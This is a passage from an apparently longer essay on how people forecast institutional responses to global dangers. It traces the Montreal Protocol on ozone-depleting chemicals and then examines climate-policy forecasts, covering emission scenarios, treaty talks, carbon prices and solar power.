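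Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are man-made gases that manufacturers put into refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. They don't burn and aren't poisonous. They also hardly react with anything, so they don't break down in the lower atmosphere or wash out with the rain. Over the years they drift up into the stratosphere, 10 to 50 kilometres above the ground, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one of an ozone molecule's three oxygen atoms, leaving ordinary oxygen. The captured atom then combines with a loose oxygen atom, which frees the chlorine to destroy more ozone. According to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a policy brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, one chlorine atom can destroy over 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. Ozone absorbs most of the sun's UV-B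 radiation, which damages DNA and can cause skin cancer. Some CFCs last for more than a century, so ozone loss continues long after emissions stop.

### From the theory to the treaty

In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. Industry and other scientists criticized it fiercely. Richard Benedick, who later led the American delegation to the treaty negotiations, told the American Physical Society in 2001 that news coverage between 1976 and 1978 had persuaded millions of Americans to stop buying CFC sprays, and that the market collapsed before the government regulated it. The United States and some Nordic countries then banned CFCs in most aerosols.

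After that the effort stalled. *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances* (Mitchell, 1995), a case study for university students, includes a timeline of American plans for further rules, then Ronald Reagan's election, then a control plan from Canada and the Nordic countries that the United States and Europe rejected. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and monitoring but required no cuts. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Benedick (2005) told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that American and Japanese satellites had not revealed this "ozone hole" because their computers automatically discarded any reading so far below what the models predicted.

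Formal talks on CFC cuts began in December 1986. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which called for a 50% cut in CFC production by 1999 and for regular reviews of its terms. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists concluded that ozone had already thinned over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and that CFCs and related chemicals had caused the Antarctic hole. The treaty's members agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. Over the years they extended the list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90.

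### What people expected in 1986 and 1987

Benedick said in 2001 that while the talks were going on, in 1986 and 1987, few observers believed governments could agree on strong controls. In 2005 he described only the start of the talks, when "few gamblers would have wagered that they could succeed". Both statements are weak evidence, because they are memories and because an unexpected treaty reflects well on Benedick, who negotiated it.

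Papers that American officials wrote before September 1987 offer a check. Many of them are in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. In February 1987 Paul Gigot, a journalist on a White House fellowship, wrote a memo complaining that the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were calling for a 95% reduction in CFCs, when he preferred a freeze. He questioned the science and warned that the government might find itself on the same side as Germany's Green Party. He argued that strong controls were a bad idea but didn't dismiss them as impossible.

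The outline of the treaty existed by April. A US government paper from before 19 June, also published by the National Security Archive, describes a draft from that month's negotiating round, with a freeze within two years of the treaty's entry into force, a 20% cut after four years and a further 30% after six or eight. The two cuts add up to the 50% in the treaty that governments signed five months later. John Whitehead, then acting secretary of state, wrote after the April round that the talks had advanced significantly and that he hoped for an effective protocol in September. Diplomats routinely write encouraging letters, so this one is weak evidence of the odds he would have given.

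Much of the remaining doubt was about the U.S. government. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and his allies in the cabinet opposed the second cut, as did the European Commission, Japan and the Soviet Union. At the end of May, a U.S. Department of State (1987) memo urged Secretary of State George Shultz to write to the attorney general, who chaired the cabinet council handling the issue, to "re-establish a credible" negotiating position. Reagan met the council on 18 June and wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Within a week he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. The National Security Archive's editors call what happened in between something of a mystery, but mention Shultz's interventions, an economic analysis and the Iran-Contra scandal, which was then weakening the administration's conservatives.

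Benedick's narrower claim therefore holds up better. In December 1986 the most recent precedent was Vienna, where governments had declined to make any cuts, so extending that trend would have produced a pessimistic forecast. By the following April, officials were arguing about the size of the second cut. None of these papers contains a probability, and all of them come from one government in which each side had a reason to make the treaty sound achievable or alarming. They are consistent with a treaty that was very unlikely at first and quickly became more likely, but they can't show what the odds were.

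Whether the sceptics were right also depends on what "strong controls" means. If it means the 95% cut that the American negotiators originally wanted, the sceptics were right about September 1987, and governments proved them wrong only in 1990. If any substantial binding cut counts, the sceptics were wrong within nine months of the start of the talks.

Mitchell's case study includes an exercise that is a better test than anyone's memory. Students get a timeline of the science, the press coverage and the moves by industry and governments, with the years replaced by letters, and say at which point theory would have led them to predict agreement. Hiding the years removes some of the hindsight but not all of it, because most students know that a treaty exists and the exercise has them predict only when it would come.

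### How far the treaty outran its own schedule

The negotiators who did expect a treaty also underestimated how much it would achieve. The protocol's schedule was a kind of forecast of the response, since it showed how much the signatories thought they could promise. It called for half of CFC production to end by 1999, and industrial countries ended nearly all of theirs by 1996. Benedick said in 2005 that this was faster than any of the negotiators could have dreamed possible. Richard Smith, who led the American side in the 1990 talks, attributes the protocol's success to the process it started for reviewing and revising its terms, rather than to the 1987 text (Smith 2010, in *Climate Change Negotiations*).

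Officials also underestimated how many countries would take part. In June 1987 White House staff wanted American negotiators to aim for participation "well above the 50%" they apparently had in mind. That was a negotiating target and perhaps not what anyone expected, but 198 parties have since ratified the treaty, including every member of the United Nations. Early in the talks an Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Governments responded to this objection by giving developing countries later deadlines and setting up a fund to pay for their switch to other chemicals.

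Not all of this was sleepwalk bias, because the negotiators had also underestimated the danger. Their models predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years at existing emission levels, yet the 1988 panel found that the loss had begun long before. Scientists then calculated that the Antarctic hole would be permanent if chlorine concentrations stayed constant. Governments did more than they had planned partly because they learned that more was needed. This is the reassuring case of the two described earlier, in which people respond more readily to a graver danger.

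That connection depended on a loss that instruments could measure, and the measurements nearly came too late. Chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled, from a natural 0.6 parts per billion to over two, before it visibly affected the ozone, which then collapsed within a few years. If the threshold had been higher, emissions would have kept growing for longer without visible harm, and because CFCs last so long, more of the damage would have been unavoidable by the time anyone saw it.

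The State Department and the EPA had argued inside the government that a treaty with only a 20% cut would in some ways be worse than none, because it would convey "a false sense of having taken sufficient action". A first step can reduce the pressure for a second, but the 50% cut didn't do so, even though it was also far too small. Governments could reconsider the cut at regular reviews, and the 1988 findings gave them a reason to.

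### Forecasts of cost and of substitutes

In May 1987 the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had been sceptical of regulation, estimated that the proposed freeze and 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, and that a further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700. It put the benefits of the first step at about 100 times the costs. Benedick thought the analysis dismayed the opponents and won over some undecided officials.

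The estimated benefits were so much larger than the estimated costs that the cost forecast did not need to be very accurate. If the cuts had cost ten times as much as the economists assumed, the benefits would still have been ten times the costs. Few proposals to reduce a catastrophic risk have such a large margin, so the ozone case is weak evidence of how governments behave when an error in the cost estimate could change whether the benefits exceed the costs.

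The forecast of benefits was probably less reliable. In the economists' estimates, the first step accounted for 93% of the lives saved, which made the second look like a modest addition. Two years later governments knew that the Antarctic hole would persist even with both steps. The EPA has since estimated that the treaty, with its later amendments, will have prevented about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That is more than twice the total estimated in 1987, although the two estimates may not cover the same people or rest on the same assumptions.

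Opponents of controls also made forecasts about technology. According to Benedick, the governments of Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union insisted that alternatives to CFCs did not exist, cost too much or would not work. These claims were mostly wrong. The telephone company AT&T and a Florida citrus grower developed new solvents for cleaning circuit boards. Greenpeace and a former East German firm produced a refrigerator without CFCs, which manufacturers later sold across Europe. Chinese producers replaced styrofoam with a material made of grass and straw.

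The European position rested largely on data from a few companies that made CFCs, so it is hard to know whether anybody believed it. A manufacturer that says no substitute exists may be making a sincere prediction or protecting its sales. Kennedy's estimates of nuclear risk are also hard to interpret, because he had reasons to sound more alarmed than he was. Interested parties can distort forecasts of institutional responses in either direction, so their private estimates, where they survive, deserve more weight than what they told negotiators.

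The pessimists were right about a few uses. Aircraft still carry halon 1301, a fire-suppressing relative of CFCs, because nothing else works as well, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Some substitutes also caused new problems. Manufacturers eventually turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and IISD notes that governments did not consider this when they accepted them. In 2016 the parties amended the treaty at Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce HFCs as well.

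### What the response achieved

To estimate what the treaty prevented, atmospheric scientists simulate the "world avoided", in which CFC use keeps growing. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA ran a model in which ozone-depleting substances increased by 3% a year. By 2065 the model's ozone layer had lost two thirds of its 1980 ozone, and the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled during summer in the northern middle latitudes.

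The simulation is a good guide to the danger if nobody had acted, but it overstates what the treaty alone achieved. It assumes that people would have kept buying more CFCs every year even as sunlight became visibly more harmful. Americans had already given up CFC sprays in the 1970s because of a theory that was still disputed. The State Department also expected American courts to force the EPA to impose cuts at home if the talks failed. Without a treaty, the response would probably have been later and patchier, and nobody knows how much ozone it would have saved.

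The atmosphere has improved slowly. Since about 2000 the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica has fallen by roughly a third relative to the level before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The United Nations' 2022 assessment projected that under current policies ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

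The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of progress. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because an unusually strong ring of polar winds prolonged the ozone loss. It measured 10.5 million square miles at its peak. In ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), Newman estimates that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been the same as in 2000, so the fall in those levels made it roughly 9 to 16% smaller. The treaty's full effect is larger, because without it the levels would probably have kept rising after 2000.

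### The test of CFC-11

Governments can report that they have kept a promise when they haven't. The treaty required every party to stop making CFC-11, used mainly to blow foam, by 2010, apart from small exempted uses. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than it should have. They calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production.

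The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using the banned gas. In 2019 scientists used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase, or somewhat more, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chinese authorities inspected factories and tightened enforcement. Two studies in 2021 showed that global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase by 2019.

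Compliance had therefore failed for about six years before outsiders noticed, and it recovered within about two years once they did. The treaty's reporting system missed the violation. Scientists caught it because they were measuring CFC-11 in the air independently of what governments declared, and because the gas has no natural source that could explain the increase. A treaty on a danger that leaves no such trace would be much harder to enforce.

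Reported figures still need this kind of check. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the treaty has eliminated 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. It also describes a gap between the HFC-23 emissions that governments report and the amount that scientists infer from the air. The treaty exempts chemicals used as raw material for other products, and the 2022 assessment found that some of these were escaping in larger amounts than expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). These leaks and debris from spacecraft could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The treaty's parties postponed a decision on the raw materials when they met in November 2025.

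### Whether profit or alarm produced the treaty

The ozone problem was easier to act on than most global dangers. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. Those companies had the laboratories to develop replacements and could hope to sell them. American producers also faced possible national rules, because environmentalists had sued the EPA and Congress was threatening to cut CFCs unilaterally and restrict trade with countries that did not follow. A treaty would also bind these producers' foreign competitors.

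Some observers conclude that commercial interest decided the outcome. In the 1970s DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were harmful, then spent years disputing that such evidence existed. It backed international controls in 1986, shortly before the formal talks began. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA, told TIME that Reagan was supportive, especially once it was clear that business backed the idea and that there was a market for alternatives. On this view, the ozone treaty is a poor precedent for dangers that the companies responsible would lose by ending.

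The European producers are the main difficulty for this argument. Britain's ICI, France's Atochem and Germany's Hoechst sold the same gases as the American companies and could have sold the same substitutes, yet they resisted controls. Their executives sat on official delegations, and Benedick's team once found a European Community negotiating instruction written on Atochem's letterhead. When an industry has few producers, they can organise obstruction as easily as agreement. One obvious difference is that the American companies faced the threat of regulation at home, because voters, campaigners and judges had taken the science seriously. If that threat explains why the American companies behaved differently, alarm about the ozone layer came first and changed what was profitable.

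The timing of DuPont's later decision also suggests that it was responding to the evidence. It called for a complete phase-out in March 1988, within weeks of the panel's findings on ozone loss. The evidence had changed a great deal, but the market for substitutes can hardly have changed in those weeks. Some companies also seem to have cared more about settling the science than about defeating controls. The American chemical manufacturers' association opposed controls, but when the British government stopped paying for its scientists' ozone measurements in Antarctica in 1985, the association paid for them to continue.

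Sources disagree about how much the ozone hole contributed to the treaty. According to IISD, its discovery "spurred on" governments. Benedick says that during the talks most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes, and that the case for cuts rested on theory. Both may be right, since a hole that scientists could not yet explain could still frighten the public and Congress. Shultz also thought that Reagan's skin surgery and love of the outdoors may have helped him grasp the problem, and no forecaster could have modeled those influences.

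*Global environmental politics*, an article from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reverses the commercial argument, suggesting that the struggle over business interests and domestic politics delayed action and may have caused serious damage that governments could have avoided. Thirteen years passed between the theory and the treaty, and CFCs released during that time will remain in the stratosphere for decades. The response was adequate in that it should eventually remove most of the danger, but it was slow enough that Antarctica will probably have an ozone hole every spring until the 2060s or later.

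## Forecasts of emissions, treaties and carbon prices in climate policy

Diplomats who had watched the Montreal Protocol succeed hoped the same sequence would work for greenhouse gases. Governments signed a general convention on climate change in 1992 and agreed on binding cuts for rich countries at Kyoto in 1997, but they did not then tighten the cuts quickly, as they had for ozone. Carbon dioxide (CO2) comes mostly from burning coal, oil and gas, which still supply most of the world's energy, so a few companies could not solve the problem by selling a different product.

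Few dangers have produced as many published forecasts as climate change. Forecasters have tried to predict how much CO2 the world would emit, what governments would agree to, and how fast clean technology would spread. These forecasts are best judged separately because their errors differ in direction. For example, energy analysts were far too pessimistic about solar power, while American electricity companies were too optimistic about carbon prices.

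### How a baseline became a forecast

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, relies on scenarios, which are internally consistent descriptions of how population, incomes, energy use and emissions might develop. Teams of modellers produce the scenarios, and climate scientists use them to calculate warming. In a *baseline* scenario, modellers assume that governments adopt no new climate policy, and some also leave out existing policies. They need this baseline to estimate what a policy would achieve.

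Business-as-usual risk includes the effects of whatever governments are already doing, which a baseline leaves out. This difference hardly mattered when governments were doing almost nothing, but it grew as they passed more laws.

In 2011 researchers published four standard pathways for climate models, each named after the extra heating it would cause by 2100, in watts per square metre. In the highest, RCP8.5, annual CO2 emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. According to *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, about nine in ten of the no-climate-policy scenarios available at the time had lower emissions. RCP8.5 did not look absurd, because global emissions had just risen 30% in a decade and clean energy was expensive, but its designers meant it as a worst case.

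Many scientists nevertheless presented RCP8.5 as the most likely business-as-usual future. Hausfather and colleagues blame this partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) describes how official reports encouraged the misreading. The IPCC's 2019 report on the oceans focused on RCP8.5 and the lowest of the four pathways, and the 2018 US National Climate Assessment compared RCP8.5 with the second lowest. Neither report called RCP8.5 "business as usual", but both used it as the reference, so readers would naturally take the difference between the two pathways as the benefit of cutting emissions.

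Having only four pathways made this worse. The median baseline in the IPCC's 2014 assessment was closer to RCP8.5 than to any of the other three, so a researcher who wanted to study a world without climate policy would have picked RCP8.5 as the nearest match, even though most baselines were below it.

In May 2026, after scientists had dropped the highest emissions pathway from the next round of modelling, President Trump posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections "were WRONG". The IPCC had never predicted that emissions would follow the highest pathway, RCP8.5, or assigned it a probability. But scientists had called it business as usual, which made the accusation easy to make.

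### Why emissions grew more slowly than the baselines

Burgess and colleagues compared the IPCC's baselines with what happened between 2005 and 2017. They used the Kaya identity, which splits emissions into four factors:

CO2 emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × CO2 per unit of energy

The equation is true by definition, since the terms in the middle cancel. The growth rates of the four factors add up to the growth rate of emissions, so an analyst can see which factor the modellers misjudged.

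Emissions from energy grew more slowly than in 83% of the baselines from the 2014 assessment and 73% of those for the next one. The modellers forecast population accurately. At the global level, they were also about right on energy per unit of income, and they slightly overestimated CO2 per unit of energy. Most of the gap arose because income per person grew more slowly than they had assumed. If modellers overestimate income growth by one percentage point a year and get everything else right, emissions after twelve years will be about 11% lower than projected.

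For rich countries, the recession of 2008 and 2009 explains nearly the whole error. In developing regions, the scenarios overshot by roughly one to three points a year, too much for the recession to explain. Burgess and colleagues think the timing better fits other events, such as the Arab Spring, the Syrian civil war and Venezuela's inflation crisis.

Venezuela's collapse reduced emissions, but it was not a climate policy. The baselines for these years missed mainly because of an error about the economy, so they offer little evidence on whether forecasters misjudged the policy response. This evidence is also limited because the data end two years after governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which each country sets its own climate target. The Kaya identity can't identify causes either, since a subsidy for efficient cars and a rise in the oil price would both show up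 as less energy per unit of income. But the other three factors were so close to the projections that a large, unexpected response before 2017 is hard to reconcile with the data.

Burgess and colleagues also compared the baselines with projections to 2040 by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, mostly of rich countries, on energy. CO2 per unit of energy accounts for much more of the difference for these later years than for earlier ones. The IEA expected coal use per person to fall even under existing policies, whereas the highest baselines projected that it would grow several-fold by 2100, partly because the modellers assumed that solar power would stay much more expensive relative to coal than it did.

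### Whether people lowered the risk

The philosopher Toby Ord gives people more credit in *The Precipice Revisited*, saying that humanity's response has cut emissions below business as usual and so lowered the risk. He contrasts this with the change in estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow if the amount of CO2 in the air doubled. The IPCC has narrowed the likely range from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C, which makes extreme warming less probable. That change came from scientists learning that the worst cases had been less likely all along, rather than from anyone's action.

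Ord draws the right distinction, but emissions don't belong entirely on the side of human action. The three reasons a city might escape flooding also apply to emissions. Climate policy prevented some, as dikes prevent floods. The slow growth that Burgess and colleagues found was more like a run of dry winters. Some of the feared emissions would probably never have occurred, even without policy or slow growth.

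Roger Pielke, a political scientist and one of Burgess's co-authors, favors this last possibility almost exclusively. He relies on a 2017 paper by Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi, who traced the coal-heavy scenarios to systematic errors in outlooks for fossil fuel production and judged RCP8.5 "exceptionally unlikely". Pielke argues that if the scenarios were wrong from the start, climate policy has accomplished very little.

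That conclusion is too strong. Even if RCP8.5 was impossible, policy could still have lowered emissions below a more reasonable baseline. Hausfather and colleagues try to estimate by how much, starting from the average of the baselines in the IPCC's most recent database, which leads to about 3.5 °C of warming above the pre-industrial level by 2100. Their central estimate for current policies is 2.8 °C, so they credit policy and technology with about 0.7 °C. By their estimate, the remaining 1 °C of the difference between RCP8.5 and current policies was never likely to happen.

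Nobody can know what would have happened otherwise, so the 0.7 °C estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too low because modellers built many of the baselines after solar power had already become cheaper, so the comparison misses some of the progress. It may be too high because the newest scenarios assume lower incomes per person than the old ones, and the part of the difference due to lower incomes is not a response to climate change.

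Governments gave a more flattering account at COP30, the UN climate conference held in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025. In their joint decision, which appears in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026), they acknowledged "significant collective progress". They said expected warming had fallen from more than 4 °C before the Paris Agreement, "according to some projections", to 2.3–2.5 °C if countries fully implement their latest pledges.

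Both figures in that comparison favour the negotiators. The earlier one is higher than the forecasts the IEA and Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates national policies, made before Paris, which were about 3.5 °C and 3.6 °C. The later one assumes that every government keeps its pledges. Climate Action Tracker has also estimated warming under the policies in force each year, and that estimate fell by 1 °C, from 3.6 °C in 2015 to 2.6 °C in 2026, while the governments' numbers imply a fall of at least 1.5 °C. Pielke calls the governments' version misinformation, which seems harsh because their sentence includes both qualifications. But a reader who skips them would credit the response with at least 50% more progress than the like-for-like figures support. Even the 1 °C fall is not all due to Paris, since solar power would probably have kept getting cheaper without the treaty.

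### The highest pathway in the new scenarios

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out the scenarios that climate modellers will use for the IPCC's next assessment. They write that the emission levels of the previous highest scenario, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. The first two are at least partly responses to climate change, so the change of scenario partly reflects how people have reacted.

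Climate scenario designers have also stopped using baselines without climate policy. Their High scenario has emissions "as high as plausible" and assumes that governments roll back existing policies. Their Medium scenario freezes policies as of 2025, which is close to the assumption behind business-as-usual risk. Other scenarios describe stronger action, starting at different times.

For *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the final versions through a simple climate model. The High scenario leads to 3.3 °C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.6 °C to 4.9 °C in the same model for the highest scenarios of the three previous generations. CO2 emissions in High from 2024 to 2100 total about 3,820 billion tonnes, half as much as in its predecessor. The Medium scenario leads to 2.9 °C by 2100. With that figure, the progress that he and his colleagues estimated falls from 0.7 °C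 to 0.6 °C.

Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, points out that the High scenario's fossil CO2 total was revised down by a fifth in about three months, from 4,349 billion tonnes in the provisional version of April 2026 to 3,438 billion in the final one. A figure that changed this much in one round of modelling is a poor basis for saying precisely how wrong the earlier ones were.

At the low end, by contrast, emissions have been revised upward. The most ambitious of the earlier scenarios had emissions falling steeply from 2020, which did not happen. Its replacement allows about 310 billion tonnes of CO2 after 2023, compared with 110 billion in the old one, and warming goes well past 1.5 °C before coming back down. The modellers were describing what it would take to meet a goal, not predicting that governments would do it. But anyone who treated the old scenarios as the range of likely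 futures would have been wrong at both ends.

Van Vuuren and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the new scenarios. They say that doing so requires subjective judgements on which researchers don't agree, and they claim only that every scenario has a non-negligible chance of coming true. They therefore meet half of the recommendation for forecasts that might defeat themselves, because they state what response each scenario assumes but not how likely that response is.

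### Forecasts of the climate talks

Some of the best dated forecasts concern the treaties. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that bound rich countries without also setting targets for developing ones. Negotiators agreed on such a treaty, and no president ever sent it to the Senate for approval. The vote was more a threat than a prediction, but it was public and proved accurate, so forecasters could have used it to predict the American response.

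Before the Copenhagen conference of December 2009, many people hoped for a binding successor to the Kyoto Protocol. According to Climate Home News' *‘Predictioneers’ forecast Paris climate talks outcome with game theory*, the Dutch social scientist Frans Stokman instead predicted a weak, voluntary agreement that would slightly deepen the Kyoto pledges and include a limited fund for adaptation. He was largely right. Governments left with a short political accord under which each country would submit its own target, and the full conference took note of it without formally adopting it. He seems to have underestimated the financial side, since rich countries promised to mobilise 100 billion dollars a year by 2020, though they didn't reach that sum until 2022.

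After Copenhagen it was unclear whether the 2015 Paris conference would produce any agreement. Stokman and the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who had also forecast the Copenhagen result, joined a team that set out to predict the Paris outcome and then grade the predictions. *Predicting Paris* (Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2016) used a survey of experts and two computer simulations of the bargaining. Before the conference, Detlef Sprinz announced forecasts on more than ten issues, including how countries would share the effort, how much money rich countries would provide, and whether the treaty would cover damage that can no longer be avoided.

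Both simulations start from estimates of where each government stands on an issue, how much it cares and how much influence it has. In Stokman's Exchange Model, simulated governments give way on issues they care little about in return for support on issues that matter more to them. In Bueno de Mesquita's Predictioneer's Game, they pressure one another or yield over repeated rounds, until none expects to gain by continuing.

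After the conference, the team coded the treaty text on the same scales and compared it with the predictions. The experts' combined prediction was significantly more accurate than those of individual experts, and the two simulations did not differ significantly in accuracy.

Experts gain more from averaging their forecasts when they disagree more. Suppose three experts rate how strict a rule will be on a scale from 0 to 10 and answer 2, 5 and 8, and the final text rates a 6. Their squared errors are 16, 1 and 4, which average 7. The squared error of their average answer, 5, is 1. The difference between these two errors always equals the variance of the answers, which here is 6.

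Pooling forecasts can't remove an error that all the forecasters share. If every expert had underrated the negotiators' willingness by three points, their average would also be three points too low. Sleepwalk bias would be a shared error, so a ranking of forecasting methods doesn't show whether forecasters as a group were too gloomy about Paris.

Sprinz and colleagues still provide a set of response forecasts, published in advance and then scored against a fixed text, which the nuclear and ozone cases lack. The scoring did not cover what governments would do after signing that text, the Paris Agreement. The first step went faster than planned, as the agreement came into force in November 2016, though negotiators had intended it to apply from 2020.

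### Carbon prices and American reversals

Companies that build power plants have to forecast policy decades ahead, because a coal plant may run for forty years and a tax on CO2 could make it unprofitable after five. From the late 2000s many American electricity companies therefore included a future federal carbon price in the long-term plans they file with state regulators. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits, which would have created such a price. The Senate never voted on it, and as of 2026 the United States has no federal carbon price.

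These companies had money at stake and no obvious wish to alarm anyone, yet they overestimated the response. It is hard to tell how badly they misjudged it, because a planner who sees an even chance of a 30-dollar price and an even chance of none may plan for 15 dollars, and a price of zero does not prove those odds wrong. Many companies made the same assumption, but their forecasts all depended on one decision by one legislature, so their errors amount to little more than a single observation.

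Where a carbon price exists, it is an ambiguous measure of the institutional response. The European Union has run a market in emission permits since 2005. In 2013 the price fell below five euros a tonne, mainly because the recession had reduced industrial output and left companies with permits they didn't need. The low price was therefore not proof that Europe had given up on climate policy. The same slow growth also pushed emissions below the baselines. The price rose to about 100 euros in early 2023, after governments had tightened the supply of permits.

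The Obama administration's 2015 Clean Power Plan was meant to cut CO2 from US power plants to 32% below the 2005 level by 2030. The Supreme Court suspended the rule before it took effect, and the Trump administration repealed it in 2019. Power plant emissions still reached the plan's target that year, eleven years early, largely because cheap natural gas, wind and solar power had displaced coal. An electricity company that decided against a coal plant because it expected a carbon price therefore made a good decision based on a wrong forecast.

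Congress eventually passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. It offered tax credits for clean energy but did not set a general price on carbon. Forecasters had little time to anticipate it, because in mid-July Joe Manchin, the senator with the deciding vote, appeared to have ended the negotiations, and many commentators said the effort had failed.

Much of the law didn't last. In July 2025 Congress cut short the tax credits for wind and solar power. President Trump had ordered US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office that January, and it took effect a year later. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the basis for federal limits on emissions from cars and power plants. Hausfather and colleagues add that the administration is restricting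 new clean energy projects and ordering coal plants to stay open despite their high costs. C2ES's *COP30 Mitigation Ambition Reflections* (2026) lists the American withdrawal among the strains that make consensus harder at the talks. In their Belém decision, the remaining governments could only hope that the agreement "will once again enjoy near universality".

The ozone treaty may have misled people about how durable climate policies would be, because its parties kept tightening it and no major country left. When a policy depends on who wins elections, a forecaster needs the probability that it will survive as well as the probability that it will pass. If each presidential election brought a 30% chance of repeal, to use an illustrative figure, a law would have a 34% chance of surviving three elections. Someone who gave the Inflation Reduction Act good odds of passing and then counted its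 benefits through 2035 would have been wrong about most of those benefits.

### Solar power

In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar panels, the IEA projected 244 gigawatts for 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had roughly 2,000 gigawatts, about eight times the projection, by the end of 2024. The agency raised its numbers in later editions, but through most of the 2010s it still projected that annual installations would stay roughly level, and each year the world installed more. Burgess and colleagues note that energy agencies also underestimated the growth of wind power and the decline of coal.

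Part of the explanation is that the IEA's main scenarios assume roughly the policies governments have already adopted or announced, so each new subsidy makes the projections too low. Governments kept adding subsidies, and solar panels became cheap largely because governments paid for them while they were expensive. Hausfather and colleagues describe how American laboratories developed solar cells in the 1950s and the US Department of Energy helped bring them to market in the 1970s. Subsidies in Germany and Japan then paid for large-scale installation in the 1990s and 2000s, and China later invested heavily in factories.

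Errors in forecasts of solar installation also reinforce themselves, because the price of panels depends on how much has been installed. As a rule of thumb, the price has fallen by about 20% each time total installed capacity has doubled. Growth from 23 to 244 gigawatts is a little over three doublings, which would cut the price by about half, while growth from 23 to 2,000 gigawatts is more than six doublings, which would cut it by about three quarters. An analyst who expects slow installation will therefore expect high prices, which will seem to justify the forecast of slow installation.

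The solar record is probably the best example of sleepwalk bias in the climate case, because analysts underestimated for years what governments and firms would do. It is not proof, though, since not all of the action was a response to climate change. China also wanted an export industry, and the American programme of the 1970s owed a good deal to the oil crisis. A forecaster who thought only about how much people feared global warming might have judged that fear correctly and still predicted too little solar power.

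People also remember the solar forecasts because solar power did so well. Carbon capture, which traps CO2 at a power plant or factory and stores it underground, did poorly. A 2009 IEA roadmap called for 100 large projects by 2020, but only about two dozen were running by then. The roadmap was a plan rather than a forecast, but governments and companies did far less than the IEA thought feasible. Each capture plant is a large, separate engineering project, so builders could not learn from repetition as solar panel makers did.

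The newest scenarios rely heavily on technologies of this less proven kind. Hausfather reports that every scenario that limits warming relies on removing CO2 from the air, by planting forests or by industrial means. The scenario with the largest removals takes out 2,360 billion tonnes by 2150, an average of about 19 billion tonnes a year, which is nearly half of what the world now emits. If removal develops as solar power did, these scenarios underestimate what is possible, but if it develops as carbon capture did, they include removals that will not happen.

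### The response stage by stage

Nearly all governments recognized climate change as a danger in the 1992 convention, when the warming was still barely visible in the measurements. Forecasters rarely discussed whether a government might later withdraw that recognition, as the United States in effect did when it revoked its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health.

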